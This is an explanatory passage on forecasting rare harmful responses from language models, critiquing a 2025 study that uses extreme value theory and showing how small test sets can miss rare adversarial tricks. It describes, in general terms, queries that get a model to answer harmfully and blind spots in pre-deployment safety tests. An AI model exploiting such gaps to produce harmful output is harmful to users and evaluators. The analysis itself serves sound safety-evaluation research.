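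Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst risks in deployment from a smaller set of test queries. They use extreme value theory, under which the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three families of distributions. An analyst can fit such a distribution to the riskiest test queries and extend it to rarer, more dangerous ones. Because sampling harmful answers took a lot of computation, Jones and colleagues measured each query's risk by the probability of a specific harmful answer they had written. Importance sampling could instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer.

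*Estimating Tail Risks* also tests a simpler forecast that doesn't fit a distribution. If a share F of the test queries has a risk at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

The test used 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, 30% to make the forecasts and 70% to check them. The forecasts matched the results well. But the split was random, so by our calculation practically every request had rewordings in both parts. The test therefore shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

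If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds the threshold, the equivalent of a clean audit, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. Yet even if the rewordings are independent, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of queries above the threshold is 0.13%. At that share, the chance that at least one of 5,400 new queries exceeds the threshold is 99.9%.

Fitting a distribution avoids a forecast of zero by assuming that the pattern in the data continues beyond it. In another example of our own, 100 of 1,000 test queries have a risk above 1 in 100,000, ten have a risk above 1 in 10,000, and one has a risk above 1 in 1,000. Extending this pattern to a million queries gives a forecast of ten with a risk above 10%. If one query in 5,000 uses a trick that works half the time, the test set has an 82% chance of containing no such query, but a million queries would include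 about 200. When the test set contains none, the error bars on the forecast would cover only the uncertainty in fitting the pattern to queries without the trick.
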